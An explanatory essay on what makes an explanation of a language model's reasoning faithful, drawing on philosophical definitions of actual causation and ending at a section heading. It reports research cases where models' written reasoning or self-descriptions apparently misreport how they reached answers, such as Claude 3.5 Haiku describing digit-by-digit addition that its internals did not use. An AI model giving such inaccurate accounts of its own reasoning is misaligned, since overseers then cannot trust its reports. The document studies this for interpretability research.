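# Actual causation and the definition of a faithful explanation of model reasoning

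## What a faithful explanation is supposed to report

A language model can give reasons for its answer, and researchers can explain the answer by tracing the computation that produced it. Researchers call either kind of explanation *faithful* when it correctly reports what led the model to its output, so whether an explanation is faithful depends on what caused the output. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked for decades on what it takes for one particular event to have caused another, a relation they call *actual causation*, and their results bear directly on which explanations are faithful.

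*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and tells it to think step by step. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root, 13, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. Every step is correct. Suppose the same model also answers 30 when told to reply with the number alone. It could have memorised the result, since the 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks. Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

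What a faithful explanation should report depends on what "because" means in "the model answered 30 because it had worked out the sides". If it means that the model would not have answered 30 otherwise, the claim is false, since the model could have recalled the answer from memory. If it means that the written steps produced the final number on this occasion, the claim may well be true. The model may have copied 30 from the last of its six steps, or it may have recalled 30 from memory and not used the steps. Reading the steps does not show which happened, and neither does deleting them and checking whether the answer changes.

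Such cases are common on easy questions. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-32B answer 800 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, once directly and once after written reasoning. It scored 94.5% directly and 95.2% with reasoning, and the reported counts imply that it got about 740 of the questions right both ways. Some of these correct answers may come from benchmark questions in the training data, but recalling an answer doesn't require written steps either. Written reasoning can still make a large difference, since it raised the same model's score from 39.9% to 93.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

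Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the same thing in a model's internal activations. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe had over 90% confidence in the final choice before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. A probe can detect information whether or not the model's later computation uses it, so this result doesn't establish that the model had already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested probes just before a small model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. Their probe for the upcoming name was right 96.6% of the time, while their probe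 for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and probe design, the final-answer probe was the more accurate one. Boppana and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, which is closer to the deletion in the triangle case. On the easier of their two benchmarks, the forced answers already had high accuracy at the start of the reasoning.

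### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged the field to distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The terms were older, but many papers mixed them up or did not say which one they measured. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was dangerous. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has nothing to do with how the model arrived at the prediction.

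Jacovi and Goldberg also imagined a system that explains a model's output by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct outputs, but the highlights misreport what the model relied on. So neither the usefulness of an explanation nor people's approval of it measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness at all, because anyone who could judge it by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

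That paper also argues that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. It acknowledges that it found no standard answer in the literature to what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them, only tests that rested on differing assumptions.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead evaluates explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Even researchers who agree on the wording of a definition have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers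 assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Two kinds of explanation

The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Unlike a historian's account of a war, it can be part of what it describes, because the model reads the text after writing it. On hard problems it evidently is, as the GSM8K scores show. A chain of thought can therefore fail as an explanation in two ways. The answer may not depend on the text at all, or it may depend on both the text and other things that the text misdescribes or omits.

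Researchers build the other kind of explanation from a model's internals, and it is never part of the model's input. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. An *attribution graph* shows, for a single prompt, which internal features contributed to which others and to the output.

The two kinds of explanation can disagree about the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph contained features that work like a lookup table, such as "add something near 36 to something near 60", alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the result, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It gave that description after the answer, so the description could not have caused the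 answer. The graph seems more reliable here, but it is also an interpretation, and its faithfulness needs testing as much as that of the model's own account.

### How a transformer reaches an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the way transformers work makes these questions hard. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

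Each token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. Each layer contains two kinds of component, both of which read from the stream and add their results to it. Feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs) process each position separately, while *attention heads* move information from one position to another.

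In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head at position *i* adds the following to the stream there:

Σ*ⱼ*≤*ᵢ* *aᵢⱼ* *xⱼ* *W*

Here *xⱼ* is the residual stream at position *j*, *aᵢⱼ* is the weight the head gives to that position, and *W* is a matrix that training has fixed for the head. The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones.

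The final answer comes after both the prompt and the chain of thought, so attention heads at the answer's position can draw on either. When the model writes its last "30", they can attend to the 5 and the 12 in the user's question as well as the 13 and the 30 in the reasoning. The prompt can therefore influence the answer both through the written steps and by a *direct route* that skips them, and the architecture does not require the model to use the written steps.

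### Causal models and the but-for test

A *causal model* is a set of variables with equations that specify how each variable depends on others. In the triangle case, *R* is the number at the end of the reasoning, *A* is the final answer, and the equation *A* = *R* means that *R* determines *A*. An *intervention* sets a variable directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. If an experimenter changes *R* from 30 to 32, the causal model predicts that *A* becomes 32. If the experimenter changes *A* to 32 instead, *R* stays at 30. Interventions can therefore show which variable influences the other, while ordinary runs would show only that the two numbers agree.

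This model is too simple for the case, since *A* stays at 30 when the reasoning is missing. It needs a third variable, *K*, for the answer the network can produce from memory. The new equation could take at least two forms. In the first, *A* equals *R* whenever there is written reasoning and *K* otherwise. In the second, *A* always equals *K*. The text produced the answer only under the first equation. Both equations give 30 if someone deletes the text, so distinguishing them requires a different intervention, such as editing the text to read 32. The first equation then gives 32 and the second gives 30.

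Interpretability researchers have an advantage here over historians and courts. As Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out, a network's computation graph is by definition a full causal graph of how inputs become outputs. Researchers can set any activation to another value and rerun the network. They usually report the result as an *indirect effect*. For an input *x* and a component *V* with its normal value *v*, this is

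*m*(*V* = *v* | *X* = *x*) − *m*(do(*V* = *v*′) | *X* = *x*)

where *m* is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, "do" marks the intervention, and *v*′ is the replacement value. The choice of *v*′ matters a good deal. A zero, an average over many inputs and a value from a different prompt can each pick out different components as important.

This subtraction is a version of a much older idea, the *but-for test*, which counts an act as the cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. Researchers routinely make the same inference about language models. Ferrando and colleagues describe a method in which researchers remove an input token and conclude that it has no influence if the output probability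 does not change. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupt one step of a correct chain of thought and let the model continue. If it still reaches the right answer, they infer that the written chain did not causally determine the output.

In Jia and Mu's experiments with Gemma-2-9B-IT on GSM8K, the planted error reached the final answer in only 3.9% of continuations. In Kurtulush's experiments on the same benchmark, answering without written reasoning lowered the accuracy of each of three models by more than 50 percentage points. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the models differ and Jia and Mu kept only problems that their model had already solved. The two results need not conflict, because a solution can depend on some written working even if no single line of it is indispensable. After one damaged line, the model still has the question, the earlier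 lines and room to write more. The result of a but-for test therefore depends on what the experimenter removed and what stayed in place.

### One run and the average over many

Philosophers distinguish singular (or actual) causation from general causation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains. "This head caused this answer" is a singular claim about one run of a model, whereas "this head matters for this task" describes a general tendency. Evidence for one kind of claim can be poor evidence for the other.

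Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page from an interpretability project, gives the example of an attention head whose effect averages 0.5 over 100 inputs. If 1 means the head makes all the difference to the output and 0 means it makes none, the head might contribute 0.5 on every input, or it might be decisive on 50 inputs and irrelevant on the other 50. In the second case, "this head caused this answer" is true for half the runs and false for the rest, and you can't tell from the average which runs are which. If effects can be negative, 75 inputs at +1 and 25 at −1 would also average 0.5.

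Chain-of-thought prompting can change results on individual questions without changing the average score. Kurtulush's smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 90.5% on ARC-Challenge both with and without written reasoning. But reasoning first changed whether the model was right on 78 questions, with 39 going from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often slide from interventional claims to counterfactual ones. Intervention experiments support claims about how an edit changes some measure over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims are about whether a change would have altered the output for a particular input, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the narrowest counterfactual claims, because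 a researcher who has the weights can turn off random sampling, rerun one prompt with one activation replaced, and see the output. The rerun cannot settle, however, whether a but-for answer, even an exact one for a single run, answers the causal question.

Most faithfulness metrics use either the but-for test, which removes the supposed cause and checks whether the output changes, or a *sufficiency test*, which keeps only the supposed cause and checks whether the output stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg already found both in the literature of 2020, applied to the supposedly important parts of an input. The two tests disagree in the triangle case. Deleting the reasoning leaves the answer at 30. Deleting the question but keeping the reasoning very likely does too, since the number is in the last line of the reasoning. So neither the question nor the reasoning caused the answer by the but-for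 test, but both did by the sufficiency test.

Suppose one fire burns down a house just before a second fire would have done so. Halpern and Pearl note in *Causes and Explanations* that they and many juries would call the first fire the actual cause, although the house would have burned down either way. Theories of actual causation exist because simple tests fail in known kinds of case: a backup would have produced the same outcome (preemption), two causes are each enough alone (overdetermination), or an event changes only the route to an outcome that would have happened anyway (a switch). All three can occur in a network that has a direct route past its own reasoning and many components that add to the same stream. The remaining questions are what each faithfulness metric measures in such cases, where its verdict is wrong, and what a definition of faithfulness would have to specify to get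 them right, including how much detail to use in describing a cause.

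## Formal definitions of an actual cause

Philosophers test definitions of actual causation mostly on small invented stories. They write each story as a causal model, usually with variables that equal 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then compare the causes a definition implies with the ones most people would name. The method is rough because people disagree about some of the stories, but three stories are enough to distinguish most of the leading definitions.

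### Three test cases

In an example of preemption from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later. In an example of overdetermination, two fires reach a building together, and either alone would have burned it down. In a switch example, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light comes on whichever circuit is live. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives equations for all three. In the bottle example, *ST* and *BT* stand for the two throws, *SH* and *BH* for each rock hitting the intact bottle, and *BS* for the bottle shattering.

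| Case | Equations | What happened | Without the candidate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *SH* = *ST*; *BH* = *BT* and not *SH*; *BS* = *SH* or *BH* | *ST* = 1, *BT* = 1, *SH* = 1, *BH* = 0, *BS* = 1 | *ST* = 0 gives *SH* = 0, *BH* = 1, *BS* = 1 |
| Overdetermination | *Y* = *X1* or *X2* | *X1* = 1, *X2* = 1, *Y* = 1 | *X1* = 0 gives *Y* = 1 |
| Switch | *C1* = *S*; *C2* = not *S*; *Y* = *C1* or *C2* | *S* = 1, *C1* = 1, *C2* = 0, *Y* = 1 | *S* = 0 gives *C1* = 0, *C2* = 1, *Y* = 1 |

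The outcome is still 1 in every row of the last column, so Suzy's throw, the first fire and the switch all fail the but-for test. Billy's throw and the second fire fail for the same reason, which leaves the broken bottle and the burned building with no individual cause under this test. Only an intermediate event in the switch case, *C1* = 1, passes. If the switch stays at 1 and someone cuts the first circuit, both circuits are dead and the light goes out.

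Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't, that each fire was a cause, and that the switch only determined the route. David Lewis, whose work started the modern debate, thought that cases like the fires produce no clear judgement and shouldn't count for or against a theory.

If the model copied 30 from its written steps, the triangle problem has the same structure as the rock example, with the written result corresponding to Suzy's rock and the memorised answer to Billy's. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds it hard to see how the but-for test could be wrong when it identifies something as a cause, and faults it only for missing causes. If that's right, a change in the answer when the reasoning is deleted is good evidence that the reasoning was a cause, provided that the deletion disturbed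 nothing else.

### Chains of dependence

In Lewis's 1973 theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event *e* depends on an event *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*. The event *c* causes *e* if a chain of events leads from *c* to *e* and each event depends on the one before it.

Defining causation by a chain of dependence handles some kinds of preemption well. For example, two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. A fires, and B sees this and holds his fire. The death doesn't depend on A firing, because B would have fired if she hadn't. But the bullet's being in mid-air depends on A firing, and the death depends on the bullet, since B has given up by then.

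In the rock case, the chain breaks because *SH* depends on *ST* but *BS* does not depend on *SH*. If Suzy's rock had vanished just before it hit, Billy's would have shattered the bottle. Philosophers call this *late* preemption, because the backup is still under way when the outcome happens, and they call the assassins' case *early* preemption. The switch case has an unbroken chain, since *C1* depends on *S* and *Y* depends on *C1*. Under Lewis's definition, then, the switch is a cause and Suzy's throw is not, which is the reverse of the usual judgements. Neither fire counts as a cause, because that case has no intermediate events to form a chain.

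One repair is to describe the outcome in more detail. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, so that exact shattering depended on her throw. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it finds too many causes: if a full stomach slows a poison, eating dinner counts as a cause of the victim's death. In his 2000 theory, he instead considers small changes to the candidate cause. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently, while similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. But Billy could also have thrown early enough to beat Suzy, so the theory needs a way to decide which changes are small enough to count.

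Some effects don't vary in this way. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, Joe can't drink his favourite cocktail from the bottle that night. This would have been true at the same time and in the same manner if only Billy had thrown, yet they count Suzy's throw as its cause. A model's answer is often similar, since the token "30" is the same whether the model copied it or recalled it, although its probability may differ.

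### Holding other events fixed

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it in altered circumstances. They published a definition in 2001 and tightened it in 2005 (they define explanation separately). In the 2005 version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a witness, meaning a set of other variables *W* with chosen values *w*, that passes two checks. (a) With *W* = *w*, changing *X* to some other value *x*′ stops the outcome. (b) With *X* = *x*, the outcome still happens when any or all of the variables in *W* take their chosen values, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
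3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions. *X* can be several variables at once, and this condition prevents "dropping a match and sneezing" from being the cause of a fire.

Suzy's throw is a cause, with *BT* = 0 as the witness. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't. The same argument for Billy's throw sets *ST* = 0. It passes check (a) but fails check (b), because Billy's rock never actually hit the intact bottle. If *BH* is reset to its actual value of 0 while Suzy isn't throwing, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. In the example with two fires, each fire is a cause, with the absence of the other as the witness. The switch is also a cause, because moving it to 0 turns the light off if the second circuit is held dead, as it actually was.

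The 2001 definition was looser, so it counted some events as causes that the 2005 definition rules out. For example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots: *D* = (*A* and *B*) or *C*. Suppose A loads, B doesn't shoot and C does. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of death, because it would have been decisive if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 definition also requires checking the situation in which only C's action changes. The prisoner then survives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading fails check (b).

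Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition by allowing witnesses to take only their actual values. The second condition becomes

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ

Here *M* is the causal model, *u* the background conditions, φ the outcome and *w* the values that the variables in *W* actually had. The formula means that φ does not occur if we set *X* to *x*′ and hold *W* at *w*. Check (b) then holds automatically, and the definition takes less computation to apply.

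Under this definition, we can't suppose that Billy didn't throw, but we can freeze the fact that his rock didn't hit. With *BH* = 0 frozen, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because freezing variables at their actual values never makes the outcome depend on it. The switch is again a cause, since the witness *C2* = 0 is an actual value.

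The new definition treats the fires differently. If we hold the second fire at its actual value, the building burns whether or not the first fire occurs, and the same holds with the fires swapped, so neither fire is a cause by itself. The building is saved only if both fires are removed, so the pair *X1* = 1 and *X2* = 1 is jointly a cause and each fire is only *part of a cause*. Halpern sees this as an advantage because it distinguishes this case from one in which the building burns only if both fires are present, where each fire is a cause by the but-for test. He adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the new definition.

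Later work also holds parts of a situation fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives a more abstract definition, based on causality conditional on certain features staying fixed. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), the claim about Suzy depends on a context, in her case Billy's miss.

### Which witnesses are fair

The two earlier definitions allow a witness to hold variables at values they did not actually take, which can produce implausible causes. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under these definitions, the people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory. But they become causes if there is a third candidate, C, even if C gets no votes. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could have forced a tie by also choosing C. The 2015 definition avoids this result because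 it only holds variables at their actual values, and the eight voters did not in fact switch.

In another counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee after the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the earlier definitions, the antidote is a cause of the person's survival because it would have saved them if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. The equations are the same as for the two fires, since either the antidote or the absence of poison is enough for survival. A definition that considers only the equations therefore can't classify both fires as causes without also classifying the antidote as one.

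Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from such problems that causality must involve more than structural equations. The usual addition is a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and a witness then counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. This can also explain why people blame a gardener for dead flowers and not the Queen, although the flowers would have lived if either had watered them.

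Halpern also uses normality to deal with the switch example. In the witness there, the switch directs current into the second circuit but the circuit stays dead. That is less normal than what happened, so we may ignore it. But Suzy's witness under the 2015 definition looks just as odd, because Billy throws accurately and Suzy's rock isn't there to get in the way, yet the bottle still isn't hit. Lee and Bareinboim object that the causal model does not contain a normality ranking. For a neural network, it is also unclear what would make one combination of activations more normal than another, and different rankings could give different causes.

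Dyrkolbotn raises another problem for the 2015 definition. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under that definition, Jane's action is neither a cause of Bob's death nor part of one, because changing Julie's dose alone is enough to save him. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, saving Bob requires changing both women's actions, and Jane's action becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal status should depend on options that Julie didn't take. The original and 2005 definitions count Jane's half dose as a cause in the first version. Similar questions arise for network components, many of which add their contributions to a single sum.

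### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's *NESS* test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, even if other sufficient sets also existed. Wright wanted a test that doesn't depend on what would have happened without the condition.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, writes this with structural equations. *C* = *c* is a direct NESS cause of *E* = *e* if there are actual facts *W* = *w* such that

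- *C* = *c* and *W* = *w* together guarantee *E* = *e* through the equation for *E*, whatever values the other variables take, and
- *W* = *w* alone does not guarantee it.

A NESS cause is anything connected to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes. Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees that the bottle shatters, so her throw is a NESS cause. Billy's throw is not, because it starts no such chain. Each fire guarantees the outcome by itself, so both fires qualify. The switch also qualifies, because a chain connects it to the outcome through the first circuit.

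The NESS test gives the expected answers about the rocks and the fires, but it gives an implausible one when Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does. The fact that Suzy's rock doesn't hit is a necessary part of what guarantees that Billy's does, and his hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. A causal chain therefore runs from Suzy's *not* throwing to the shattered bottle, which Beckers calls unacceptable. The test also doesn't count Jane's half dose of poison as a cause when Julie was free to give any amount, because Julie's whole dose was sufficient alone.

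*The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2017) counts *C* = *c* as a cause of *E* = *e* if it is a NESS cause and some other value *c*′ would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. This excludes the switch, because moving it to 0 would have lit the light through the second circuit. It keeps the fires, because the absence of a fire does not help to burn anything down. Unfortunately, it also excludes Suzy's throw, because if she hadn't thrown, her not throwing would have been a NESS cause of the shattering, by the chain through Billy's rock.

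*A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2018) extended the equations with timing, so that a definition can use the fact that Suzy's rock arrived first. Beckers later proposed the *counterfactual NESS* (CNESS) definition, which needs no timing. It requires that *C* = *c* be a NESS cause along some path, and that some alternative value *c*′ not be a NESS cause along that path or any part of it. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered by a path through *BH*, which is not on her path, so her throw again counts as a cause.

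However, the switch works through *C1* when it is 1 and would have worked through *C2* if it were 0. Because CNESS compares these paths and they differ, it counts the switch as a cause again. Lee and Bareinboim say that Beckers did not discuss this consequence. By their analysis, his 2025 definition for models with chance, in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, also counts the switch as a cause.

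### Dependence and production

The verdicts so far, together with those of Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, are these:

| Definition | Suzy's throw | Each fire | The switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | no |
| Lewis's chains (1973) | no | no | yes |
| Halpern and Pearl (2001 and 2005) | yes | yes | yes |
| Halpern (2015) | yes | part of a cause | yes |
| NESS test | yes | yes | yes |
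| Beckers and Vennekens, without timing | no | yes | no |
| Beckers (CNESS) | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim | yes | yes | no |
| Usual judgement | yes | yes | no |

All of them reject Billy's throw. The disagreements have a common source, which Hall described in 2004 when he suggested that people have two concepts of causation. In one, an effect *depends* on its cause, meaning it would not have happened without it. In the other, a cause helps to *produce* its effect through a chain of intermediates. Usually the two go together, but Suzy's throw produced the shattering even though the shattering didn't depend on it. A definition built on dependence therefore needs some device, such as a witness, to reveal a hidden dependence, and the same device also reveals one on the switch.

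Halpern and Pearl replied that one definition can serve both purposes, because check (a) partly captures dependence and check (b) partly captures production. In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Beckers and Vennekens make dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary. Researchers who build on Hall's distinction still disagree about what production is. Lee and Bareinboim describe the switch as a case of dependence without production, but they explain their definition's rejection of it by saying that both settings produce the light, each through its own circuit. Under the second description, the switch does produce the outcome but has no advantage over the alternative.

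Their definition combines the two concepts. *X* = *x* causes *Y* = *y* if there are an alternative value *x*′ and a witness that satisfy three requirements:

- **Dependence.** Changing *X* to *x*′ with the witness in place changes *Y*, and no part of that combined change is enough alone. The witness may take invented values, but it may include only variables that the change to *X* would not itself have altered.
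- **Production.** A path runs from *X* to *Y* outside the witness. Every intermediate on it changes value, and every intermediate is itself a cause of *Y* = *y* by this same definition.
- **Asymmetry.** If *X* had been *x*′, then *X* = *x*′ would not have met the first two requirements for *Y* = *y*.

For Suzy, the witness is *BT* = 0, which is allowed because her throw has no effect on whether Billy throws. If neither of them throws, the bottle survives. Her hit changes from 1 to 0 and is a cause of the shattering. Her not throwing could not have met the dependence requirement, since throwing would have shattered the bottle anyway. Billy's throw fails the production requirement because *BH* is 0 whether or not he throws, as his rock never hits the intact bottle. Each fire qualifies as a cause, with the absence of the other fire as the witness. Moving the switch alters both circuits, so neither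 can be in the witness, and without a witness the light stays on when the switch is moved.

Lee and Bareinboim believe that theirs is the first definition using only structural equations to get all these cases right. It has a serious weakness with early preemption, though. Beckers discusses an assassin-in-training who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve:

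*Victim* = *Trainee* or *Supervisor*; *Supervisor* = not *Trainee*

Lee and Bareinboim's definition implies that the trainee's shot did not cause the victim's death, although nearly everyone would say it did. The shooting has exactly the same equations as their example of a switch that turns on a light directly and also controls a relay that turns the light on if the switch does not, and their definition does not count the switch as a cause.

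They accept that early preemption has the form of a switch and suggest two ways to handle it. One is to record who brought about the outcome, so that "killed by the trainee" and "killed by the supervisor" become different values. Halpern and Pearl had considered doing the same for the bottle and thought it bordered on cheating, because the modeller has to identify the cause before recording the outcome. The other is to treat the supervisor's decision as a free choice and hold it fixed, following a legal doctrine on voluntary intervening acts. This seems hard to apply to a neural network, whose components don't make voluntary choices.

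Roughly, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther count something as a cause if adding it to a partial description of what happened, one that leaves the effect open, makes the equations imply the effect. Their approach differs in not comparing the actual situation with a counterfactual one. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) sets out the two cases they rely on most. In early preemption, *D* = *C*, *B* = *A* and not *C*, and *E* = *D* or *B*, with *A* = *C* = 1. In the simple switch, *B* = not *C* and the rest is the same, without *A*. If you leave *A* and *C* open in the first case, *E* is open too, and adding *C* = 1 makes the equations imply *E* = 1, so *C* is a cause. In the switch, the equations imply *E* = 1 whatever the value of *C*, so no partial description leaves the effect open and *C* can't be a cause.

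Andreas and Günther reject any definition that gives the wrong verdict on either case. This is a strong standard, since researchers still disagree about the switch. Their own verdict on the trainee also depends on whether the model has a variable such as *A* for the supervisor's readiness to shoot. With only the two equations above, the victim dies whatever happens, and the trainee's shot is not a cause.

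### Verdicts depend on the variables

The same sensitivity affects the rocks. Remove the two hits from the model by substituting their equations into the last one:

*BS* = *ST* or (*BT* and not *ST*)

This is logically equivalent to *BS* = *ST* or *BT*, the equation for the two fires. Suzy and Billy are now interchangeable, so any definition that counts both fires as causes must count both throws as causes. If the modeller also treats Billy's throw as a fixed background fact, *BT* = 1, the equation becomes *BS* = *ST* or not *ST*, which is the equation for the switch with its circuits removed. The bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, and her throw is no longer a cause. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that any definition that does not count switches as causes must exclude Suzy's throw in this reduced model, so the difference between preemption and switching has to come from the variables.

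Halpern and Pearl conclude from the rock-throwing example that, to show which of two candidates was the cause, a causal model needs a variable whose value depends on which one it was. In a trial over a shooting, this might be the side on which the bullet entered. In the triangle problem, it would have to be something in the network that differs between copying 30 from the text and recalling it. No definition can distinguish copying from recall if the only variables are the prompt, the presence of reasoning and the answer.

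Whether flipping a switch counts as a cause can also depend on the choice of variables. In Hall's example, a railway switch sends a train down one of two tracks, which join again before the station. If one variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival under any of the Halpern–Pearl definitions. If each track has its own variable, flipping is a cause under all of them. Halpern and Pearl defend this, arguing that separate variables represent separate mechanisms, each of which could break down on its own, and that the position of the switch matters if the other track might be out of order. Halpern also considers a model whose variables record whether each track is blocked. In that model, the flip is a cause under the earlier definitions but not under his 2015 definition.

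Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. Halpern considers a forest that burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. If the model has variables for just the lightning, the match and the fire, each of the first two is only part of a cause under his 2015 definition. Each becomes a full cause if the model also has variables for whether the fire started through lightning alone, the match alone or both together, because holding the first two of these at 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning, and equally on the match. If the only added variable is whether the match acted alone, the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one. Halpern thinks the results should differ in this way, because a modeller who adds such variables cares about how the fire came about.

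The verdict also depends on how finely the model describes the outcome. In an example from Lee and Bareinboim, Alice and then Bob send a file to a server. If the server keeps only the first file, the outcome is "Alice's file" and only Alice's request caused it. If the later file overwrites the earlier one, only Bob's request caused the outcome. If the server keeps both, both requests are but-for causes. But if the model describes the outcome only as "some file is there", all three policies have the same causal structure as the example of the two fires. The four definitions that Lee and Bareinboim compare agree on all these cases, so the description of the outcome can settle a question that people might have expected the definition to settle.

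Hall thought it silly to make causation relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl count the relativity as a strength, because it shifts the debate to which model better represents the situation, a question courts already argue about. But there may be no natural place to stop adding detail to a model. Lee and Bareinboim cite a 2016 theorem of Halpern's about adding variables to a model without changing any of its existing counterfactuals. As such variables are added, the verdict under the Halpern–Pearl approach can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely, unless normality assumptions prevent it. Lee and Bareinboim prove that a verdict of "not a cause" is stable under their own definition in certain conditions, but they leave open whether their verdicts hold under such extensions in general. Using a network's computation graph as the model doesn't remove the problem, because researchers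 still choose whether their variables are single activations, attention heads or whole sentences of reasoning.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions treat causation as all-or-nothing, which hides a difference between an effect with one backup and an effect with many. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a *degree of responsibility*:

1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of changes to other variables that makes the outcome depend on the candidate. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side is already decisive, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to change sides to make another voter decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. Each of the two fires has a degree of 1/2, because only the other fire has to be removed. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

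The score depends on how much redundancy there was, and it can fail to reflect how much each cause contributed. Halpern describes two companies that poison the fish in a river, A with 100 kg of pollutant and B with 60 kg. If 50 kg is enough to kill the fish, the formula gives each company 1/2 under the 2005 definition, although A dumped far more. If it takes 80 kg, A gets 1 because B's 60 kg would not have killed the fish alone. B's score then depends on what else A could have done. It is 1/2 if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg, and 0 if A's only choices were 100 kg or nothing.

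## Tests that remove or alter the chain of thought

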